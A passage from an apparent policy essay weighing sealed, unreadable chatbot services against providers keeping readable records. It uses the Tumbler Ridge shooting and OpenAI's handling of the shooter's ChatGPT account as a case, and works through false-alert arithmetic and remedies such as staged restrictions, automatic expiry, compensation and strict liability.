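OpenAI's sealed system does not cover consumer ChatGPT. If it had covered Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, the software might have connected her conversations and sent OpenAI the alert "violence, high". OpenAI could still have banned her, but its employees could not have read the scenarios she described. They would have had only the label to help them decide whether to call the police. If only 9% of alerts were correct, as in the earlier example of a provider with a million accounts, reporting every alert would have sent the police to about ten innocent people for each dangerous one. If only the user held the key, the police could not have obtained readable conversations from OpenAI.

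With a design like Incognito Chat, nobody at the company would have received an alert, and there would have been no ban and no debate about the police. The software could still have refused her requests. The families would have had very little to put in a complaint, because the conversations would have disappeared when she closed each chat.

The company would have lost evidence too. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and urged her to see a professional more than 500 times. The company also says that she complained about the newer versions and that her use then fell by more than 90%. IT之家 observes that the records are central to both the accusation and the defence. A company that kept no records could describe the design of its safeguards, but it could not show how they had worked for this user.

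Tumbler Ridge also shows that human review does not ensure that a danger gets reported, since people at OpenAI considered the case and decided against reporting it. But their involvement left an identifiable decision, with reasons that a court can examine and OpenAI can defend. A fully sealed service would have left no such decision for anyone to answer for.

### For and against sealing

*Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, by Barczentewicz, defends sealed services most firmly. He argues that people who don't feel safe asking a chatbot about a worrying symptom may not ask at all. If software can send flagged conversations to a human reviewer, users cannot know in advance which words it will send. Once the company holds a readable copy, courts can demand it, hackers can steal it and employees can misuse it. He accepts that regulators may eventually require a classifier that sends out flagged messages,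 but considers this a worse design. He also compares sealing to legal privilege, since "the lawyer cannot be made to disclose what the lawyer never knew", and wants the law to reward companies for being unable to read users' conversations.

Judge Corley's order supports Barczentewicz's concern about courts, because conversations OpenAI kept are now becoming public. His comparison with lawyers is weaker. A lawyer listens to the client, but a chatbot also produces answers, and the company built it. Christakis and Swire identify this as a new gap in accountability, since the provider is the source of content it cannot inspect. Barczentewicz is also defending a service that mostly refuses requests. A wrongful refusal harms a user much less than losing an account harms the security firm, so his case for sealing does not justify permanent restrictions based on sealed alerts.

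Christakis and Swire favour strong confidentiality but have more reservations. They expect companies to report fewer dangerous users, and they note that outsiders would have to review the criteria for reporting without seeing the content. They would weigh the benefit to investigators against the harm to the great majority of users, who are of no interest to the police. Swire has argued elsewhere that investigators have more material than ever from other sources, such as location records and cloud backups. This argument works well for solving crimes but is less convincing for preventing them, because the police have no reason to look at someone's location records before they suspect him.

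Others want providers to keep readable content for serious risks, as Anthropic's 30-day retention rule does. British Columbia wants a court order that changes how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, but such an order would be difficult to enforce on a service like Incognito Chat. OpenAI could read the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations but did not warn law-enforcement agencies, which will probably cite the case as a missed chance to warn them. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports that, according to the province's attorney general, the company also refused to share the chat history with the government. Keeping content makes a warning possible, but someone still needs a duty to give it and a clear rule for when to do so.

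A third group would forbid severe restrictions unless a human has read the evidence. The EU's directive on platform work comes close by requiring a human decision before a platform suspends a worker's account. Supporters can argue that whether the security firm is preparing a crime depends on its intent, and that nobody should lose an income because of a label. Human readers make mistakes too, as the evidence on automation bias shows. The larger problem is that a criminal could keep his account by withholding his records, as he could under the rule from Kadi II. Requiring a human to read the evidence would be workable if the requirement applied only to permanent termination and if an unexplained refusal to answer a specific notice could substitute for that reading.

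### Remedies that need no reading

Whichever policy prevails, a provider can reduce the harm from false flags without reading anything, starting with milder restrictions. In the earlier example, the software flags 1,000 innocent customers and 95 misusers, or about 10.5 innocent customers for each misuser. A restriction is worth imposing on all of them only if the harm it prevents per misuser is more than 10.5 times the loss to each innocent customer. With invented losses:

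| Restriction | Loss to each innocent customer | Harm it must prevent per misuser |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour block | $100 | About $1,050 |
| A week without the best model | $2,000 | About $21,000 |
| Permanent termination | $20,000 | About $211,000 |

The requirement is much stricter for security firms, because the software flags so many honest ones. If one in 100 security firms is criminal, and the software flags 60% of the honest firms and 95% of the criminal ones, it flags about 63 honest firms for each criminal one. Permanent termination would have to prevent about $1.25 million of harm per criminal firm. A serious attack on a hospital could easily cost more than that. But an attacker can often open another account, as Van Rootselaar did, so termination may prevent only part of the harm.

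A short block also prevents less harm, since a patient attacker can wait for it to end. The provider could therefore restore access in stages. For example, the firm might get back a less capable model after a day and the full service after three days, with stricter checks on individual requests.

Automatic expiry helps people who never appeal. If every restriction ends after three days unless the provider takes a further step, all 1,000 innocent customers get their accounts back, but so do the 95 misusers. Another alert about the same work should not count as a further step, but a specific notice could if the customer has failed to answer it.

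Compensation, by contrast, requires somebody to establish that the flag was false, though the provider need not read the sessions to do this. The hospital group's confirmation that it hired the firm might be enough. A provider could promise a fixed sum, such as $500 for each day of wrongful restriction, so that the firm need not prove its exact losses. But a provider that pays for every mistake it admits has a reason to admit fewer, so an independent reviewer should decide disputed claims.

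Strict liability would make the provider pay for a wrongful restriction even if it had been careful. It would no longer matter what the provider knew or whether it had chosen not to know. If each of the 1,000 innocent customers proved a loss of $5,000, the provider would owe $5 million, or $5 for each of the million accounts. The provider could spread this cost across all its customers, whereas the security firm may not survive the loss of one large contract.

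Strict liability for wrongful restrictions could also hurt the firms that most need protection. If the provider flags 60% of honest security firms and each one loses $20,000, its expected liability is $12,000 for every honest security firm it serves. It might respond by improving its classifier, or by refusing to serve security firms at all. Strict liability for missed attacks would make refusal more likely, because turning away a suspicious-looking customer would avoid both kinds of claim. A law could instead apply strict liability only to wrongful restrictions that last longer than three days. Providers could then stop a suspected attack immediately, but would have to pay if they left an innocent firm cut off for weeks.
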